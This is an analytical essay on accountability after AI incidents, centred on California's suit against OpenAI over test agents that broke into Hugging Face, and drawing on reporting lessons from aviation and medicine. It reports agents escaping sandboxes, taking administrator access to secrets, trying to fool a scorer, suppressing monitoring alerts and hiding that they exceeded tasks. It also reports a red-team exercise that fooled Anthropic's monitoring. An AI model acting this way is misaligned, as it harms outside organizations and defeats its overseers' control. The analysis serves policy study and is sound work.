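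The complaint covers more than one break-in. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents in testing more than 80 times but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, reports that the earlier cases involved the software repository RubyGems and the Wikimedia Foundation, and that agents also took data from Australian government websites. In one case, agents gained administrator access to the system that stores OpenAI's passwords and keys.

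No court has ruled on these allegations. The figure of 80 may include trivial incidents, and the gap between 80 and 27 is deceptive only if OpenAI implied it had disclosed them all. Still, a long list of earlier escapes would be strong evidence that the break-in was foreseeable. OpenAI has called the break-in rare and unexpected. AB 316 would let the company argue that in court, but the argument would be hard to make if milder escapes had already happened dozens of times.

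*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. Pusateri also pointed to the technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards, and a new framework for spotting agents that depart from their instructions. His first point has some force as a complaint about fairness, but it is a weak legal defense because a problem that every lab has identified is foreseeable. American courts have also held since the 1930s that a whole industry can be careless. In the best-known case, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the forecast, and the court held their owner liable even though few other tugs carried radios.

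The nuisance claim is the more ambitious of the two. The state has to show an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares, but the victim here was a private company, Hugging Face, which found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets. Bonta will presumably have to rely on the danger to everyone else. American courts disagree about how broadly nuisance law applies. A California appeals court applied it to makers of lead paint in 2017, while Oklahoma's supreme court refused in 2021 to apply it to an opioid manufacturer. If California wins, a judge could order changes to how OpenAI tests its models, which would matter more than a fine.

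The deception claim looks easier to prove, because the state can compare OpenAI's public assurances with its internal records and doesn't have to explain the agents' behavior. The case against Cruise was also based on the company's own statements.

The penalties are hard to predict because they depend on how a court counts violations. The maximum is $2,500 per violation for each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If each of 80 incidents counted once, the maximum total would be $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. But courts can also count every misleading communication separately, which is how Johnson & Johnson came to owe California $302 million in 2022 for deceptive marketing of surgical mesh. California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations.

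### Paying without fault

Most of these cases depend on what a company knew, which is expensive to find out and easy to dispute. Under *strict liability*, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. Product liability is a partial version because the claimant must still prove a defect. American courts apply a fuller version to unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives, and the victim must prove only that the activity caused the harm. The law professor Gabriel Weil argued in 2024 that courts should treat the training and deployment of advanced AI in much the same way.

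There is a good case for strict liability. The developer knows more about the risk than the people its system might hurt, and it can insure against the risk or raise its prices to cover it. Strict liability also affects how much of a dangerous activity a company carries out. A negligence court would ask whether OpenAI took reasonable care in running its hacking tests, but would seldom ask whether it needed to run so many agents at once. A company that has to pay for every accident will consider that itself. Strict liability also compensates the injured person even if nobody was at fault, which closes what Burton, Habli and colleagues call the liability gap.

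The main objection is that strict liability can penalize the safer option. If a self-driving car crashed half as often as human drivers do, its maker would still pay for every crash, while human drivers pay only for the ones they cause carelessly, so the safer car could cost more to insure. Ryan Abbott, another law professor, proposed in 2018 that a manufacturer that can show its machine is safer than a reasonable person should face only a negligence claim. This seems right for cars and diagnostic software, where a human does the same job and researchers can compare accident rates. It helps much less with an experimental hacking agent, because no ordinary human activity offers a comparison.

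Strict liability also compensates people more reliably than it explains what happened to them. A company that owes the same amount whatever its managers did has a strong incentive to pay quickly without explaining their decisions. If she could afford it, a patient who wants to know why her appointment disappeared might prefer a negligence trial, which would examine the managers' conduct.

A broader worry is that liability of any kind gives companies a reason to hide things. Managers who expect a lawsuit write less down and send awkward questions through lawyers. OpenAI's experience will not encourage them to be open. Its August report helped to build the case against it, and Boone reports that the complaint also uses its October disclosure that its own agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. OpenAI presents such publications as proof of its transparency, but Stanciuc reports that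 California says the company answered its subpoena mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted documents. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a company may publish what it chooses and still resist a demand for the rest.

The evidence that openness leads to more lawsuits is weaker than lawyers tend to assume. In the early 2000s, the University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation when the hospital was at fault. Kachalia and colleagues reported in 2010 that new claims fell from about 7 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient encounters, and that cases closed faster and cost less. The study covered one hospital system and had no control group, and malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan. A patient deciding whether to sue her doctor is also in a quite different position from an attorney general deciding whether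 to sue a company. Still, the results count against the idea that disclosing errors always raises legal costs.

The two debates also affect each other. In a negligence case, a memo warning that the test environment was unsafe may decide the outcome, so the company has a strong motive to prevent anyone from writing it. Under strict liability, the motive is weaker because the company owes compensation with or without the memo. But some motive remains, because the company can still hide that its system caused the harm, and because the memo would still matter for punitive damages, as the Tesla case shows. A sensible combination would be compensation without proof of fault, severe penalties for destroying or withholding records, and punitive damages only for risks that managers knowingly ignored.

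Lawmakers can also protect particular documents. American courts generally do not let a plaintiff use a repair made after an accident to prove that the defendant was at fault, because companies might otherwise leave the hazard in place. That protection often does not cover an internal report explaining why the repair was necessary. The NTSB rule goes further by keeping the agency's reports, but not the underlying evidence, out of civil suits. Extending it to independent investigations of AI incidents would let investigators like METR's write more freely without denying an injured person the logs. The rule should not cover a company's reports about itself, because such reports can be evidence of an offense, as Cruise's early reports to regulators were.

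## Do organizations learn from AI incidents?

An organization learns from an incident only if it changes something that makes a similar incident less likely. Even if the hospital compensates the patient, reports the cancellations to the health inspector and publishes a review, the scheduler may still cancel urgent referrals the following Friday. The hospital would learn by restoring the approval step, and the vendor by giving urgent referrals their own category. Reports and reviews are useful because they can lead to changes like these, but many do not.

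An organization may repair a system without learning from the incident. After OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory and resumed its tests in July 2026, the agents got back onto the internet the next day. OpenAI had closed the route they used but had not removed the impossible tasks that had led them to look for one. Learning is also hard to observe from outside, because serious incidents are rare and a year without one may be luck. Outsiders usually have to ask what the organization changed and whether anyone has tested the change.

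### Reporting in aviation and medicine

In December 1974, a TWA jet approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then asked pilots to report their mistakes, but they were wary of confessing to an agency that could suspend their licenses. In 1976, NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports.

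NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. Its staff remove identifying details before adding a report to a public database, and they send alerts about urgent hazards. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days normally avoids a fine or suspension, unless the violation involved an accident or a crime.

In 2001, a new Danish law gave air traffic controllers immunity from punishment if they reported an incident within 72 hours, except in cases of accidents, sabotage, or drug or alcohol abuse. The law also made it an offense to fail to report an incident or to reveal who had reported one. Reports to Naviair, the company that runs Danish air traffic control, rose from about 15 a year to 980 in the first year under the law.

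That comparison exaggerates the effect, because controllers now reported many kinds of events that they had not reported before. Reports of aircraft coming too close together rose from about 15 to between 40 and 50. The danger in Danish airspace is unlikely to have tripled in a year, so controllers had evidently been leaving many of these events unreported. The law threatened controllers who did not report as well as protecting those who did, so the figures don't show how much each contributed to the increase, or whether anyone learned from the reports.

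Aviation itself has failed to act on its data. In January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board then reviewed records from roughly the previous three years and found 15,214 occasions near the airport when a helicopter and a commercial plane had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 of these, they had been much closer. The Federal Aviation Administration had enough information to see the danger before the collision.

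British hospitals copied aviation's reporting systems and had a similar problem on a larger scale. By the late 2010s, England's national system was receiving about two million reports a year. In *The problem with incident reporting* (2016), the safety researcher Carl Macrae argued that health care had copied aviation in collecting reports but neglected to investigate and act on them. Managers encouraged staff to report everything and treated many reports as a sign of a healthy culture. Few people had the time or training to investigate, and staff who reported a problem often heard nothing back. Airlines that use reports well have specialists who pick out the few that reveal something new, investigate them, and check that other departments act.

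Some of aviation's advantages would not carry over to AI. Pilots have an unusually strong motive to prevent crashes, because they are on the plane. Aircraft of the same type are nearly identical and stay in service for decades, so a lesson from one remains useful for the others, whereas a developer may replace an AI model within months. A pilot usually knows when she has had a near miss, but a manager may not know that an agent has had one. METR found no case in the Hugging Face break-in where an agent tried to tell a human. Finally, the FAA can promise not to suspend a pilot's license, but an AI researcher mainly fears losing her job, and a regulator has less power to prevent that.

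### What news reports can teach

Aviation also inspired the AI Incident Database, a public collection that volunteers and editors build mostly from news stories. It was supposed to help developers avoid one another's technical mistakes, but journalists seldom know enough about a system to explain why it failed. The Tempe crash is an exception because public investigators had published the details, which allowed Macrae to identify 24 sources of risk in it.

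Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, used the database to study what people did after an incident. In March 2025 it held 962 incidents, with 4,743 attached reports. The researchers coded each incident by whether the developer and deployer were known, whether they were the same organization, and who was harmed. Since 2023, the database's editors have been tagging "responses", which they define as public official statements by a developer or deployer. The researchers read all 638 reports on the 48 incidents that had at least one response.

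Only five of the 163 tagged responses met the definition. Many of the others came from victims, parents or legislators. Some were company comments obtained by journalists or regulators, in which the company often blamed somebody else. For example, when a hospital found that a system for predicting sepsis made far more errors than advertised, the developer's spokesperson pointed out that customers could adjust the model themselves. The five official responses came from companies that could hardly deny what had happened, such as Microsoft after its chatbot Tay posted racist messages. These companies promised to learn but did not explain what they had learned or would do differently.

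Richards and colleagues conclude that an identifiable responsible party does not lead to more accountability. The same organization built and ran the system in 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of incidents with responses. Nobody knew the developer or the deployer in 9.4% of all incidents, yet these made up 29% of incidents with responses. Most of them involved deepfakes, such as the fake nude images of students that circulated at a New Jersey high school in 2023. In response, parents organized, a student lobbied Congress, and lawmakers promised legislation.

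The comparison is weaker than it looks because the editors' tags mix official responses with responses from other parties. If nobody knows who made a deepfake, no developer can respond, so every response comes from somebody else. Official responses can only come from identified organizations, and all five did. The study therefore doesn't show that anonymity produces more accountability. It does support the narrower conclusion that a company can be publicly linked to an incident and still offer no useful explanation, as happened in most cases where the responsible organization was known.

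The researchers also suggest that companies respond more seriously to harming an organization than to harming individual users. They contrast Microsoft's blog post about Tay with an official investigation it began within a month of harming an organization. That is plausible but rests on very few cases. Their examples show more strongly that companies and agencies did more when a law or a court forced them to. Detroit's police changed their rules on facial recognition after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit. The settlement bars them from arresting anyone solely because of a facial recognition match. This is learning in the strict sense because it removes a step that led to the false arrests.

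In a larger study, *What Comes After Harm?*, Xiao, Zou and colleagues examined 1,060 incidents from a different public collection. They found more acknowledgment but little reform.

| What happened after the incident | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| The organization responsible made some statement | 51% |
| Anyone offered any kind of remedy | 25% |
| Anyone made any kind of reform | 20% |
| A law or policy changed | 7% |
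| Somebody mentioned compensation | 6% |
| The organization withdrew a product or feature | 4% |

The 51% is consistent with the five official responses that Richards and colleagues found, because Xiao and colleagues counted any communication from the organization, even a vague one. Xiao and colleagues' small percentages are less reliable. They used GPT-4 Turbo to code the incidents, and its codes matched those of human coders for 87% of the actions they checked. A 13% error rate is large compared with a category that covers only 4% of incidents. But organizations communicated so much more often than they changed something that such errors can't explain the difference.

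Both collections depend on what journalists cover and volunteers submit. News stories favor surprising or controversial events, and those in the database are nearly all in English. A small team of editors submitted many of the reports about police use of ShotSpotter, a system for locating gunfire, which may make that system look unusually troublesome. The date an incident was added also doesn't reliably show when it happened. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counts 109 incidents added between February and April 2026 but notes that not all happened in those months. Neither collection records how often people used each system without trouble, so nobody can calculate an accident rate from them. They also miss problems that companies fixed quietly, so they probably understate both learning and harm.

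### The same mistake at another company

In 1974, lessons from one airline's near miss could have saved another airline's passengers. AI developers had a comparable opportunity to learn from each other's incidents in 2026. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) compares the OpenAI break-in with incidents at Anthropic and Google, whose models also reached real organizations' systems during hacking tests. In the Anthropic and Google tests, a supposedly closed environment had a live internet connection. At least once at each company, the invented target shared its name with a real organization, and the model targeted the real one.

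Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was in a good position to warn the other. Anthropic disclosed three incidents on July 30, nine days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic's review had left out some test sessions, so it did not disclose a fourth incident, from January, until September. Google's incidents happened in May but did not become public until September, reportedly because Google judged that the affected organizations had suffered no damage. That standard would also exclude near misses such as United's in 1974.

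There are some signs of learning. By the end of August, Anthropic had described several changes to its tests, including stronger isolation, clearer instructions about which targets are allowed, and checks that a task can be solved. The last change addresses the impossible tasks that OpenAI had blamed in its report five days earlier, so Anthropic may have learned from OpenAI's incident as well as its own. Raftari relied on the companies' accounts and press reports, and Google had published no technical report, so it is hard to judge how well any of the repairs work.

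### Who has to report what

Lawmakers have begun to replace some of this voluntary disclosure with legal duties.

| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A high-risk system on the market leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days after the provider learns of it; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread breach | The market regulator in the country where it happened | No automatic publication |
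| California's SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen or altered model weights or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some kinds of deception by a model against its developer | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable public authority in an emergency | Anonymized yearly summaries, starting in 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents, defined much as in California | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | A yearly report from that office |

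California's law has been in force since January 2026. New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027, as does Illinois's SB 315, which imposes similar duties. From 2028, the Illinois law also requires large developers to hire independent auditors every year. These auditors could check whether a company has made the changes it promised after an incident. Article 73 depends on the AI Act's postponed rules for high-risk systems, so it will probably have little effect before December 2027.

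The triggers for reporting matter more than the deadlines. The Hugging Face break-in was among the most serious AI incidents of 2026, but it is not clear that any of these laws would have required OpenAI to report it. Article 73 would not have, because the Act exempts such research. Under California's law, loss of control counts only if it kills or injures somebody, and a catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The remaining possible trigger is deception. The agents did try to fool the test's scorer, but the law covers only deception that undermines the developer's controls or monitoring and materially increases catastrophic risk. It also excludes tests designed to provoke such behavior. ExploitGym was designed to test hacking, not deception, so lawyers could reasonably argue either side of whether the incident had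 to be reported.

These laws therefore mostly cover disasters, whereas aviation learned much from near misses, which are far more common. Lowering the threshold also causes problems, as the hospitals found. If every developer had to report every agent that exceeded its instructions, a small state office would quickly receive more reports than it could read. A better law might require developers to record near misses but report only new kinds, and let the office inspect the rest.

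Confidentiality is also harder to arrange for AI incidents than in aviation. Once NASA removes a pilot's name from a report, she is hard to identify among hundreds of thousands of others. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, and editing would not disguise a report about 700 agents breaking into a company that hosts AI models. A regulator may therefore be unable to publish a lesson without identifying the developer. It could privately brief the other developers who need the lesson, but the public would then have to trust that somebody had acted on it.

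### METR's list and METR's proposal

METR, the nonprofit that later investigated the break-in, had already begun collecting cases that such laws would miss. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a trial assessment of the risk from AI agents that developers use internally, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI participated. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases, collected for that report, in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. METR scores each case on how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task and on what it did to hide this. In 25 of the 44, the agent knowingly exceeded its task and acted to hide it.

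METR's list can include incidents that hurt no one, so it is closer to aviation's near-miss reports than the news databases are. But the 44 cases are only the ones METR knows about, out of a vast number of agent runs, so they can't be used to estimate how often agents misbehave. Ranking companies by their number of cases would also be unfair, because a company that looks harder for cases and shares more of them will appear to have more.

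In July 2026, shortly after OpenAI's disclosure, METR proposed that companies log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Independent researchers would lead the investigations or at least review them closely. Each investigation would establish which models took part, which safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning changed, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It would then examine whether particular training runs rewarded the behavior and whether the developer's planned fixes would remove the cause.

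The last question is most closely connected to learning, and answering it takes a lot of access. METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behavior, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar incidents. Ideally, investigators would also retrain a model without the suspect data to see whether the behavior disappeared. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and suggests quicker, narrower investigations to establish the basic facts first.

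METR then carried out the narrower kind of investigation at OpenAI, which excluded training, and the researchers could not run the main model. Although this fell well short of METR's proposal, Redwood Research, which supplied one of the three investigators, called OpenAI's release of about 1,300 transcripts an "excellent precedent". The proposal also concentrates on the agents' motives and training, so an investigation that followed it exactly could miss managers' decisions unless the interviews covered them too.

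Outsiders can also help a company learn before anything goes wrong. METR (2026) reports that one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. The exercise gave Anthropic a list of weaknesses to fix. METR thinks the same trick would be very hard for current models, because the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have revealed the plan almost immediately if the software had also monitored them.

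### A board for AI incidents

All of this depends on companies agreeing to let investigators in. In 2016, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a permanent "National Algorithms Safety Board", partly modeled on the NTSB, and people have revived the idea after most major AI incidents since. A board with legal powers could demand records, choose its own questions and start work without an invitation. Congress could do some of this too. In a letter to OpenAI published by the Office of Representative Casar, members of Congress complained that the company had not released the relevant logs and called for hearings and a full investigation. But congressional committees investigate when an event is politically important, and they rarely have staff who can read an agent's transcripts.

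Britain is setting up something similar for self-driving vehicles. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to appoint inspectors to investigate incidents. Their purpose is to reduce future risks, and the Act expressly excludes establishing blame or liability from that purpose. They will have powers to enter premises and demand information, which METR lacked at OpenAI. The government plans to put the full system into effect in the second half of 2027, so there is no evidence yet of how well the inspectors will work.

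The United States has already tried a board for computer security. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts, began work in 2022 and reviewed major cyberattacks. In 2024, it concluded that a Chinese intrusion into Microsoft's email service had been preventable and that the company's security culture was inadequate. Microsoft then tied part of its top executives' pay to security, a more substantial response than most incidents produce. But the board could not compel anyone to give evidence, and some of its members worked for companies that competed with the ones they reviewed. It also had little independence, since an administration could dismiss all its members at once, as the new one did in January 2025 while they were investigating a Chinese attack on American phone companies.

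Critics of an AI board have several good arguments. Plane crashes resemble one another much more than AI incidents do, and a single agency could hardly be expert in hospital schedulers, deepfakes and hacking agents. Agencies that already investigate cars, planes and medical devices know their industries better. Investigations are also slow, and a developer might replace its models more than once before the board reported. Many of the people who can analyze an agent's behavior work for the developers or depend on them for access. The NTSB can only make recommendations, most of which need a regulator such as the FAA to put them into effect, and AI has no close equivalent of the FAA.

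The first two arguments favor a small board over no board. A small board could investigate only serious incidents caused by the most capable agents, and leave faulty cars and medical devices to the agencies that already handle them. It could also publish basic facts early, as METR did. A finding that nobody told the leaders about the message board would still be useful long after OpenAI retired the model.

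The shortage of independent experts is harder to fix, and a government board would have to pay well to attract them. The lack of a regulator is the most serious problem for learning, because a report that nobody has to answer can end up like the hospital reports Macrae described. Lawmakers could partly solve this by requiring developers to reply publicly to each recommendation. The US transportation secretary already has to respond to NTSB recommendations within 90 days. A narrow board seems worth having if it comes with that requirement, permanent legal protection for its members and the power to demand evidence. Otherwise, it would probably just produce more reports in a field that already has trouble acting on them.

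### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Even a powerful board depends on employees who will tell it what to investigate. On October 1, 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three members of its safety staff. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was METR's technical contact at the company.

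The two sides agree on very little. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company said an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI described a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose the specific reasons or link the dismissals to METR or the break-in.

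The three researchers gave different accounts of why OpenAI dismissed them. Korbak said the company told him orally that it was because of the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company's stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. According to her, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and the IT department had not acted on her request to remove it. Balesni believes that OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In a joint letter on October 8, the three denied leaking concerns about a new model to the press or doing anything wrong in their dealings with METR. They also warned that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify giving outside investigators less access.

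An outsider cannot tell who is right. Employers often have good reasons not to discuss dismissals, and a company whose agents had just broken into its own systems has reason to guard details of those systems. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. But the researchers' explanations are specific, and OpenAI could have answered them without revealing secrets, for example by saying whether it had approved the kind of material Korbak gave METR.

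The effect on other employees is the same whoever is right. A just culture requires people to know in advance which conduct their employer will punish. OpenAI's remaining staff know that three colleagues went beyond what the company allows, but they don't know what the limits are. The researchers, who have an interest in saying so, say current employees are afraid to speak up. Nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff, but a careful employee might reasonably decide to tell the next investigator as little as possible.

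Openness matters more at OpenAI because outsiders have sometimes had to uncover its incidents. According to Nolan, the company reportedly knew for months that its agents had hijacked a German wiki site, but disclosed the hijacking only after independent researchers revealed it. In the week of the dismissals, OpenAI said it had alerted more than 100 outside organizations to misaligned activity by its agents. The company has conceded that it needs clearer disclosure standards.

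The law would probably not help the three researchers. Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the legal research group LawAI, wrote on X that California protects whistleblowers who go to the government or raise concerns inside their company, but not those who go to private groups or the press. SB 53, which added protections for AI safety staff, follows the same pattern. An OpenAI researcher worried about an incident therefore has more legal protection if she reports it to California's attorney general than if she reports it to METR. Bullock thinks disclosures to outside safety groups probably shouldn't have legal protection, and a blanket rule would let employees hand trade secrets to any organization that called itself a safety group. A narrower rule could protect good-faith answers to investigators whom the company itself has invited, on subjects within the agreed scope.
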